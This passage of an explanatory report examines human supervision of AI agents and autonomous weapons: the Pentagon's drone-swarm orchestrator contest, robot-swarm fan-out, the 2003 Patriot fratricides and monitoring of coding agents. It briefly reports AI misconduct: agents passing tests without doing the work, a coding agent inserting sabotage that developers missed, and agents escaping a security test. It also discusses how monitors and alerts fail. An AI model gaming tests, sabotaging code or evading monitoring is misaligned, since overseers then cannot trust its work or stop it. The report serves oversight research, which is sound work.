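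Rank may also matter. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents were more likely to comply with unsafe requests when they had lower status than the agent asking. However, the unsafe requests included "Tell me a dirty joke", which is much less serious than an order to steal customer data.

Liu and colleagues used small models without tools, so no agent could do any damage. An AI judge decided what counted as compliance, and it found compliance noticeably more often than two other AI judges did. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a drop in compliance from 60% to 13% is large enough to make the sceptical instruction worth adopting. It might also make subordinate agents refuse legitimate orders, but the researchers tested it only on harmful tasks, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

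## The Pentagon's software for commanding groups of drones

In January 2026 the US military offered up to $100 million in prizes for AI software that would command drones, robot boats and ground vehicles. The Pentagon calls the software the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. A commander would speak or type an order, and the software would turn it into tasks for each machine. Some of these machines would carry explosives, unlike any of the subordinates in the laboratory experiments on AI agents.

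### What the contest asked for

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In its launch notice, DIU (2026) set out a series of "sprints", each harder than the last, and a company that failed one would drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the head of the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

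Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the detailed guidance for companies. A simple one is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", meaning in a diagonal line. Another is for the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This order is much harder to carry out because the software has to decide what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't specify what to do about one.

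Companies had to supply only software. According to NextGen Defense, the software had to work with existing vehicles after little modification, stay within the operator's limits, and function without cloud access. AI Spectrum India, a less authoritative source, adds that it should choose actions from "platform playbooks" and keep logs for later review. Choosing only from a playbook would make the orchestrator close to a script, but it must also adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions, so it would do some planning of its own.

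The person sets the goal, limits and priorities, and the software assigns tasks to the vehicles, directs where each one goes, and adjusts the plan along the way.

The public descriptions are vaguer about weapons. Michael Dodd, then DIU's acting deputy director, said the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems", so DIU evidently expects some of the vehicles to be armed. Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker". Neither statement makes clear whether a person would approve each attack. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for human judgement over the use of force but does not always require that approval.

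A related Pentagon experiment, held five days before the launch as part of an effort called Swarm Forge, shows how hard it can be to tell who decided what. A leader drone directed three expendable attack drones, which hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be true if the operator chose the tanks and the leader drone only had to find them again. In a real attack, it would matter a great deal whether the drone was finding a tank that a person had chosen or choosing one itself.

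### One order, from speech to vehicles

Suppose a lieutenant has to watch 60 kilometres of coast with three aerial drones, two robot boats, and a ground vehicle with a camera. She marks the coast and a forbidden zone on a tablet and says, "Patrol this coast until six, report fast boats, and stay out of this zone."

The orchestrator gives each drone a 20-kilometre stretch to fly back and forth along. It sends the robot boats to wait offshore and take a closer look at anything the drones find, and parks the ground vehicle on a headland above the harbour. The order has now become six sets of tasks, and its meaning could have changed at any of several steps.

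| Step | How the meaning can change | How the lieutenant could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Speech becomes text | Engine noise turns "stay out of this zone" into "stay over this zone" | The software reads the order back |
| Text becomes settings | "Fast" becomes "over 30 knots", and "six" becomes six in the evening | The settings appear in plain words beside the map |
| Settings become a plan | The patrol leaves parts of the coast unwatched for long periods | The map shows how long each part goes unwatched |
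| The plan becomes tasks | The drones receive the forbidden zone as a limit, but the robot boats don't | The map shows each vehicle's limits |
| Vehicles adapt | A drone follows a suspicious boat into the zone | An alarm sounds, if the radio link is working |
| Sightings become a report | "Possibly a fast boat" becomes "fast boat" | She opens the original image |

Reading the order back would catch the mistake about the zone, but it wouldn't reveal that "fast" now means "over 30 knots", because the wording hasn't changed. If smugglers come in at 28 knots, the lieutenant will get no reports and may conclude that the night was quiet.

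Some defence officials want generative AI to translate commands without controlling how drones behave, according to The Decoder. The need to define "fast" also complicates this safeguard, because the word has to become a number before a drone can act on it. If the language model sets that number, it partly controls how the drones patrol. The military could reduce this problem by agreeing on standard meanings in advance, so that the model looks up a speed for "fast" instead of generating one.

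The gaps in the patrol are harder to spot because no single instruction is wrong. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour takes about 33 minutes to cover its 20-kilometre stretch and return. If its camera can pick out boats up to five kilometres away, the far end of the stretch is out of view for 25 of those minutes. A boat doing 30 knots covers the last five kilometres to the beach in about five and a half minutes. The lieutenant asked for a patrol and got one, but a boat could land unseen at either end of the coast most of the time.

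The forbidden zone is the part of the order that most needs to reach every vehicle intact. The planner might draw routes that avoid the zone but leave the zone itself out of the vehicles' instructions. A drone that left its route to follow a boat could then enter it. Sun and colleagues' remedy for office agents, copying binding conditions down the chain unchanged, would help here too. Each vehicle's navigation software could store the zone's boundary and prevent the vehicle from crossing it, even if the orchestrator ordered it to.

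### Who entered, and what came of it

Most public information about the entrants comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. According to DroneDJ (2026), Applied Intuition led one bid that OpenAI supported.

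Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI also entered the contest, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026), although Musk had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people". Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google submitted a successful proposal, then withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review. Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

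By early December 2026 the Pentagon had not announced a winner. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a November 19 announcement in which the government said the programme had "advanced" and promised to publish the results when the contest is complete. The original schedule allowed about six months for the sprints, so the contest has apparently overrun.

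The announcement also contains no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how often the competing systems misunderstand an order or how often the operator catches the mistake. These figures would help most in judging the risk.

Companies not named in the contest's published record sell similar products. According to NextGen Defense, Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator checks a mission plan before giving each vehicle a role, then monitors progress, adjusts the tasks and writes a report for the commander. Together, these functions make up the full job of a controller, although this account comes mostly from Scout AI.

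### From one pilot per drone to one person per group

Most military drones still need at least one trained operator each for all but the most basic tasks. The Pentagon has been trying to change this for more than a decade. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes two early Navy efforts, SWARM, in which about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and LOCUST, in which drones flew choreographed ones. Defense One (2024) reported that in November 2024 the Pentagon picked Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototype software for coordinating "hundreds or thousands" of craft. The software was for Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. Replicator missed its main delivery goal in August 2025. That October, an Army general told Defense One (2025) that the Army had laid the foundation for one common control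 system for all its drones.

The software soldiers already use is more modest. Army special forces fly small drones by voice using Primordial Labs' Anura program, and Janes reported plans to test it with several types of drone in regular units. In May 2026, Shield AI said that the Pentagon had chosen its Hivemind software for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that destroys itself on impact. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) quotes the company's promise that groups of these drones will coordinate and adapt in real time "based on warfighter input". That phrase could cover anything from approving each target to pressing a launch button. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* reports that the Pentagon has also selected 25 companies for the next round of Swarm Forge. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants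 swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* said in early 2026 that true military swarming was largely unproven in combat.

Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its frontline units in 2025, yet Defense One's article on the challenge describes those units as operating them one at a time. An army with enough pilots can evidently fight a very large drone war without an orchestrator.

Reliable public information about China is scarcer. Small Wars Journal summarises an argument that the United States is focusing on buying drones while its adversaries master the software that commands them. This may be right, but outsiders would find it hard to check. A video of a hundred drones taking off together would show that they can fly in formation, but not how much their software decides or whether it would work under jamming.

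### A command for autonomous warfare

The orchestrator is now part of a larger reorganisation. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It would go further than the smaller autonomous warfare command he created earlier, which DIU's *Autonomous Warfare* calls "sub-unified". A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the new headquarters, and its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, also speaks for the orchestrator programme.

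*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo, dated November 30, that calls for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and for the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. The command needs legislation from Congress. If Congress does not pass it, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

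The memo also orders work on new career fields for robotics, which could determine who learns to command groups of machines and what they learn. Its mission statement is about building cheap unmanned forces at scale and "winning the cost exchange", and doesn't mention how people would supervise them. This suggests that the new commander will have to show results on scale and cost.

A single headquarters could make the orchestrator more dangerous if every unit uses the same software, because they would all share any flaw in it. It could also make the orchestrator safer by requiring every product to display its settings in the same way. The article that Small Wars Journal summarises recommends that the government own the orchestration software, build evaluation of the AI into it, and train troops with it from the first day. Ownership would at least let the military inspect and fix the software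 without waiting for a supplier.

### Scarce pilots, speed and misread orders

The simplest military argument for an orchestrator is that American commanders can't spare a pilot for every drone. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a single competition. Flying 5% of them at once would take 3,000 people with one pilot per drone, but only 150 if each person commanded 20 drones. A soldier staring at a screen also isn't watching for danger.

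The drawback is that an AI now interprets the orders. In *Team Players*, an article on voice command of undersea vehicles, Strachan warns that language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions", so small differences in phrasing could have severe consequences. Enemies could also attack the model with hidden instructions or corrupted training data, which Strachan thinks may be easier than conventional hacking.

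Human subordinates misread orders too, so armies have them explain an order back before they act. The orchestrator can do the same every time, and can show its interpretation as numbers and lines on a map. This check is more useful for orders given an hour ahead, like the lieutenant's patrol, than for orders shouted during a firefight, when nobody has time to look at the map.

Strachan proposes that any authority people delegate to the software should be clearly stated, constrained and reversible, and that the software should never infer it. This is fairly easy to arrange for a patrol. An attack can't be reversed, so people have to rely mostly on limiting the software's authority.

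The military also wants these systems for their speed. In the Swarm Forge test, three drones struck three tanks at almost the same time. If one person had flown the drones one after another, the second and third crews would have had time to move or shoot back. Donovan wants to use such systems "at increased speed and tempo" to overwhelm an enemy.

But suppose the three tanks are friendly and the operator marked them by mistake. Someone attacking them one at a time may hear frantic radio calls after the first hit and stop. By then, the swarm would already have destroyed all three. In Scharre's terms, the swarm has a higher damage potential.

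The military could keep much of the speed by slowing only the last step. Drones can navigate to the targets and take up positions at machine speed, then wait for a person to confirm the attack. Limiting how many targets one order can cover would also reduce the damage from a single mistake. Both measures give up some surprise, and an officer under fire may resent the delay. For unarmed work such as the coastal patrol, there is little reason to slow the machines at all.

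### When the radio link fails

Jamming may be the strongest military reason for putting an AI in command of drones. When an enemy blocks a drone's radio link, a remote pilot can't control it, and adding pilots doesn't help. A group that carries its own controller, or whose members can work semi-independently, can keep operating. The guidance for companies therefore required the orchestrator to work under "intermittent connectivity", and warned that it might eventually have to run without a cloud connection.

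The same jamming also disables the lieutenant's stop button. She is on the loop for her drones' movements until the link fails, and then she is out of the loop, even though the software and her orders have not changed.

To guard against this danger, the guidance required the display to show accurately which links were working and what the vehicles were doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is sensible, but the lieutenant still can't recall a drone she knows she has lost contact with.

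To keep some control, she has to decide beforehand what each vehicle should do if it loses contact. It could return to base, or continue until a set time and then return. For an armed vehicle, she could withdraw permission to attack as soon as the link fails. But the military would then lose the use of the drones' weapons when jamming is heaviest, so commanders would be tempted to leave the permission in place. The sample order about Line Bravo has the same problem, because if the link is down when something crosses the line, the software will have to apply its own criteria for what counts as a threat.

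### What the commander still knows

A commander could also lose track of her forces while every link is working. Donovan insists that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", but Strachan argues that as unmanned forces grow, people's attention runs short before the data does. The orchestrator therefore has to summarise, and the commander's understanding depends on what it leaves out.

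The usual answer is to keep better records. Logs would let investigators find the step where "fast" became "over 30 knots", which may be easier than working out what one tired officer said to another. Fury Orchestrator's reports for commanders serve a similar purpose. But investigators read logs after a mission, and a report written by the controller has the same weakness as the report from Tirole's production engineer.

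During the patrol, the lieutenant could check the drones' positions on a coastal radar that doesn't rely on the orchestrator, and she could open one camera feed at random every few minutes. If the orchestrator's map shows all three drones on their routes but the radar shows one inside the forbidden zone, she can find out why while there is still time to call it back.

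## Human supervisors of robot swarms and of the Patriot missile system

A lieutenant has time to check on each of six vehicles during a patrol, but not on each of a hundred, even if software passes on all her orders. In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise while the job still gets done to a required standard.

### How many robots can one person run?

The usual formula for fan-out uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again.

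fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a delivery robot can work for five minutes before it needs help, and the help takes 30 seconds, its operator can help ten other robots in the meantime, and so can run 11 in total.

Eleven robots is a best case, because she is busy every second and keeps up only if they need her one after another. If a fallen tree stops all 11 at once, the last one waits five minutes. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to remember what each robot was doing. If that takes 20 seconds, her fan-out drops to seven. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026) think that no single number fits every job. Tomašev and colleagues think the same about software agents.

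With a controller, one order can cover many robots, which changes the calculation. Julie Adams, a roboticist quoted by Oregon State University, compares the person in charge to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments. In the table, each robot can still work alone for five minutes, but the operator's job varies.

| What the operator does | Time needed | Robots she can run |
|---|---|---|
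| Gives each robot its own order | 30 seconds per robot | 11 |
| Also recalls what the robot was doing | 50 seconds per robot | 7 |
| Gives one order to each group of ten | 30 seconds per group | 110 |
| Also looks at each robot for ten seconds | 130 seconds per group | 30 |

Grouping the robots raises the operator's fan-out, the number of robots she can manage, from 11 to 110, but a brief look at each one reduces it to 30. A controller saves her time on giving orders, but the time needed for checking still grows with the number of robots unless something else does the checking.

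The formula also assumes that someone knows when a robot needs help. A robot can send a signal when it is stuck behind a tree, but it won't send one when it is searching the wrong building, because its software detects no problem.

Hunt and colleagues tested how well people notice a change in a swarm by showing 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. When the swarm grew or shrank by two or four drones between clips, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it grew by eight or more, accuracy was lower than when its size stayed the same. Some volunteers described feeling panicked. A controller that can start new subordinates could cause a similar jump in numbers without its supervisor asking for it.

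The task was artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that software could often flag a missing drone. They expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which the experiment didn't test.

### One commander, a hundred vehicles

In November 2021 a team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN put one person in charge of a large robot swarm at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban training. This was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

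The vehicles were small, fairly cheap drones and wheeled robots. They searched the town for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemy fighters, explosives and other things of interest. Some tags had a radio beacon that could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to stop its mission until a "medic" revived it.

The commander worked out of sight of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town. The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander triggered it phase by phase. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building. A program called the dispatcher then chose nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. The dispatcher did part of a controller's job, but it was more like a script than a planner because people had already chosen the tactics.

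The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more on a scale from 0 to 100 counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) reached that level.

A single commander reached the "100" in the title only with simulated vehicles included. On November 16, one commander had 91 real vehicles available and used 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, which brought the number of different vehicles the commander deployed to 103. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, all of them simulated. The team used two commanders for the largest deployment, which had 140 real vehicles in the launch area. The exercise therefore showed that one person can start and redirect a swarm of about this size, but it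 is weaker evidence that one person can supervise a hundred real vehicles that are all moving.

### What overloaded the commanders

The worst overload had little to do with the number of vehicles. On November 16, DARPA's guests watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. In that period, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5% for the rest of the shift. Vehicles were blocking one another in the launch area. A commander would normally let them sort themselves out, but this one stepped in early because the guests were watching, so some of the overload came from work that the software might have managed alone.

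The longest overload of that shift came after the guests had left and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many had been neutralised and how many needed new batteries. The dispatcher could carry out an order for dozens of vehicles, but the commander still had to find out what had happened to them.

The longest overload in the study lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the wireless network kept failing and the team had just restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles.

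Later that afternoon the team launched real drones in strong wind. The commander's display wasn't receiving data from them, and some drones of one model began falling almost immediately. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the rest of that model, but the commander couldn't issue orders until the data returned. The first attempts to recall them came about six minutes after launch. That is a long time for drones whose batteries last 10 to 20 minutes, and the delay would matter much more if the drones were armed.

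Adams and colleagues studied only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years. New operators would probably do worse. The workload figures are also rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the work, using an average from a model of a different job. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Stress can inflate the estimates because it raises heart rate without adding work.

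The "single human" also had a lot of help from other people, who swapped batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and ran the dispatcher, while the experimenter relayed messages. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. The swarm commander followed the situation but left direct command of the swarm to the operator, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and individual robots. This division seems sensible because the person giving orders doesn't also have to look for faults.

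The biggest gap is that Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked but not how many errors they missed. A supervisor can be comfortable while a robot searches the wrong building, and supervisors who trust their machines too much may have a very low workload.

### Two aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war. The other nine were enemy ballistic missiles.

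A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its software classifies whatever the radar picks up and shows the results to the operators as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, an operator is in the loop and must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the operator is only on the loop, which means supervising the system and intervening if necessary.

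In both cases the icon was wrong because the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F-18 as a ballistic missile. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, recalls ballistic missiles also appearing on the screens when there was nothing in the sky, or when the object was an American aircraft. This left the operators wondering which targets were real.

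They had few ways to check. Patriot sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that this identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. A battery's closest contact was its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

Patriot operators also had very little time. Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute an operator had to notice that something was wrong, work out what it was and decide whether to overrule the computer. If the operator overruled the computer and the missile was real, it might land on the people the battery protected.

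### The order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to put a person back in the loop by having batteries switch their launchers to standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to allow a second look at each target.

Then radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become available fired by itself. The interceptor flew towards the false missile, searched with its own radar and found the F-18.

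A human was formally in the loop, because the system couldn't fire until a person acted, but he didn't know, or had forgotten, that his order would permit it to fire. An approval step gives people control only if they understand what their approval will set off. The same problem could easily arise with software agents. An engineer who approves a controller's request to "resume testing" may not know that one of its subordinates has a purchase waiting to go through.

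An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, thinks the board judged him in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### "Trusting the system without question"

Hawley diagnoses automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias monitor a system less carefully and tend to accept whatever it recommends.

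The Patriot crews' trust in the system came partly from the Army. The software's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at much lower altitudes, where it was far easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. But the Army used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, because they arrived too fast for people to handle each step, and became very confident in it. The Army then cut crews' training and put less experienced people in important posts. By 2003, its culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Tests had already shown that the software could misclassify targets, but the operators' training, which consisted largely of drills, didn't include this information.

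Hawley isn't a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode for years, including in a 1992 paper. However, the Army's own board also criticised the drills. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and had set up the system for heavy missile attacks, which was a poor match for this war.

The board's numbers also help explain how a fairly accurate system could be so dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew could therefore be badly wrong to trust a missile warning, even if they were right that the software almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile.

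Overtrust doesn't fully explain the Patriot losses, because a more suspicious crew would still have had a failing identification system, a poor link to headquarters and about a minute to decide. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents, including the Patriot losses, to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software. Better training can't fully make up for a display that people have no good way to check.

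### More human control, at a price

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, with changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley's laboratory had made similar recommendations. But by 2017 Hawley doubted that people could do the job even with better tools. Watching a system that is nearly always right is tiring, and it leaves people with less practice for when they have to step in. Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

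The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But training didn't get much longer, and tests of new software still produced incidents of the same kind, especially when events departed from the script.

Stricter human control can also make a weapon useless. After the second loss, the Air Force allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific permission. There was often too little time to get it before a ballistic missile landed, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation against a large missile attack, because operators who insist on approving each launch would be overwhelmed.

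He is scathing about how these systems are usually supervised. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of them without clearly defining it, and in his experience this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. Such a crew has lost control passively, like the shop's engineer who can't tell when to press her stop button.

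### Thirty thousand actions an hour

A person supervising software agents usually has more than a minute to react, but has far more to review. If 1,000 agents each take 30 actions an hour, a reviewer who reads one action a minute sees 60 of the 30,000, or 0.2%. Reading them all would take 500 reviewers.

Random checks are still useful for catching common faults. If 1% of the actions are harmful, a reviewer who reads 60 at random has about a 45% chance of finding at least one in the first hour, and will very probably find one within a working day. But if only one of the 30,000 actions is harmful, the chance of catching it is 0.2%, so random checks will almost certainly miss the rare, serious actions that most need human review.

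Software can pick out suspicious actions for the reviewer, but most of its alerts may be false. Suppose three of the 30,000 actions are harmful, and the filter catches all three but also flags one in every 600 harmless actions. The reviewer gets 53 alerts an hour, which is manageable, but 50 of them are false. After a few weeks, many reviewers would start dismissing alerts without reading them properly, and the filter's accuracy would then matter less than whether they still trusted it.

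There is some evidence that people ignore such warnings. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents, and 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had put in the code. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. Like the Patriot crews who trusted their machine's warnings of danger, these developers went along with the system they were used to, in their case despite a warning.

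Even one agent can write text faster than a person can read it. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. A developer running three agents at once could therefore face about 20 times as much text as she can read.

### How developers cope

Long and colleagues, a team mostly at Microsoft, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents side by side, and eight of them usually ran three. By the fan-out formula, each of those agents would work alone for about twice as long as it needs attention. One developer with five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", as someone at the limit of their fan-out should expect.

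The researchers then built a dashboard that helped developers plan the work, kept a log for each agent and showed which agents were waiting for a person. In a trial, 16 developers finished short programming jobs at a 63% higher rate with the dashboard and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest. Fourteen of them preferred it to their usual tools. However, the developers didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them.

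With 16 people, the trial could have missed a modest improvement in control, and people's sense of control may differ from their actual control. Still, the result suggests that a tool can raise fan-out without improving supervision to match. A company would see the 63% in its delivery figures straight away but would have no similar figure for control, so it might well conclude that its developers could take on more agents.

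Developers also choose to leave some of their agents' code unread. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. But reviewing the agent's code was hard, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers call this "efficient, not perfect" oversight.

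The shortcut is reasonable when the tests are good and the agents don't cheat. It fails with agents like the ones that cheated in Vaid's experiments, whose code passed the tests without doing the work. The shortcut would be safer if the agents couldn't see some of the tests.

### Deciding before the agents start

If people can't follow the work as it happens, they can do more of their supervising beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the philosophical case for this. Its example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, but if she looks only at weekly patterns, she may find out too late that it has revealed unpublished results.

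They propose that she write down in advance what the secretary may do, which values it should respect and when it must hand a decision to her. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise the rules. They draw on an older theory of supervision in which a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Of these tasks, people do monitoring worst over long periods, so under this theory more effort should go into planning and learning. This fits what Hawley saw in the Patriot crews, and some of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study already work this way.

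Rules written in advance can fail too. The standby order in Iraq was supposed to guarantee a second look, but it failed because the tactical director overlooked how it would interact with automatic mode. If the battalion had rehearsed the new procedure with a false target, it would probably have discovered the problem without losing an aircraft. A rule that tells an agent when to stop and ask also needs to be triggered on purpose before anyone relies on it.

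### From the alarm to the stop

A problem can continue long after it is detected. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an alarm had gone off within minutes during a training run, but that the run didn't stop until hours later. If a thousand agents each took 30 actions an hour, they would take 90,000 actions in the three hours after an alarm.

Part of the delay in any such case comes after the alert, while people read it, find out whether it is serious and reach someone with the authority to act. Faster alerts do not shorten this part. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* reports that the company's new monitoring is meant to alert human reviewers within about 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. At the same rate, a thousand agents would take 15,000 actions before the reviewers had opened the alert. OpenAI says that it needs safeguards "that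 operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

One such safeguard is to let the monitor pause the agents immediately and have a person decide whether they may continue. The person can take as long as she needs because the agents stay paused until she decides. False alarms would leave computers idle and cause missed deadlines, so managers would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. For a training run or unreleased code, these disruptions are usually tolerable.

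A Patriot crew can't pause the battle in this way, because an incoming missile keeps coming while they decide. Operators of agents that run a power grid or a hospital's systems could face a similar problem if stopping the agents halfway through a job would do harm. They would need a safe state for the agents to return to, and enough practice in running the systems without them.

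## Weapons rules and the AI that commands other weapons

Most rules on autonomous weapons are written as if each weapon were a single system with its own crew, like a Patriot battery. When an AI commands other weapons, one program may choose a target and a separate machine, perhaps from another manufacturer, may hit it. The most relevant rules are a Pentagon directive already in force and a text that diplomats in Geneva spent three years negotiating.

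### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

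Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify a level. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't have to mean manual control. An officer who decides when, where and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then finds its own target.

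Before the military starts formal development of an autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. A similar panel must approve it again before troops receive it, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent. Weapons with only semi-autonomous modes are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming weapons, and non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical force.

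The 2023 version still appears to be in force in December 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the definitions, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published one since.

### Twelve drones and a controller

Suppose an army captain has an AI controller and twelve attack drones. Each drone homes in on the target it receives and can't look for another. If the captain picks out a rocket launcher and sends a drone at it, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. If she instead tells the controller to destroy any rocket launcher in a certain valley before noon, the controller searches the drones' video, finds the launchers and assigns a drone to each. The drones' software hasn't changed, but no operator has selected their targets.

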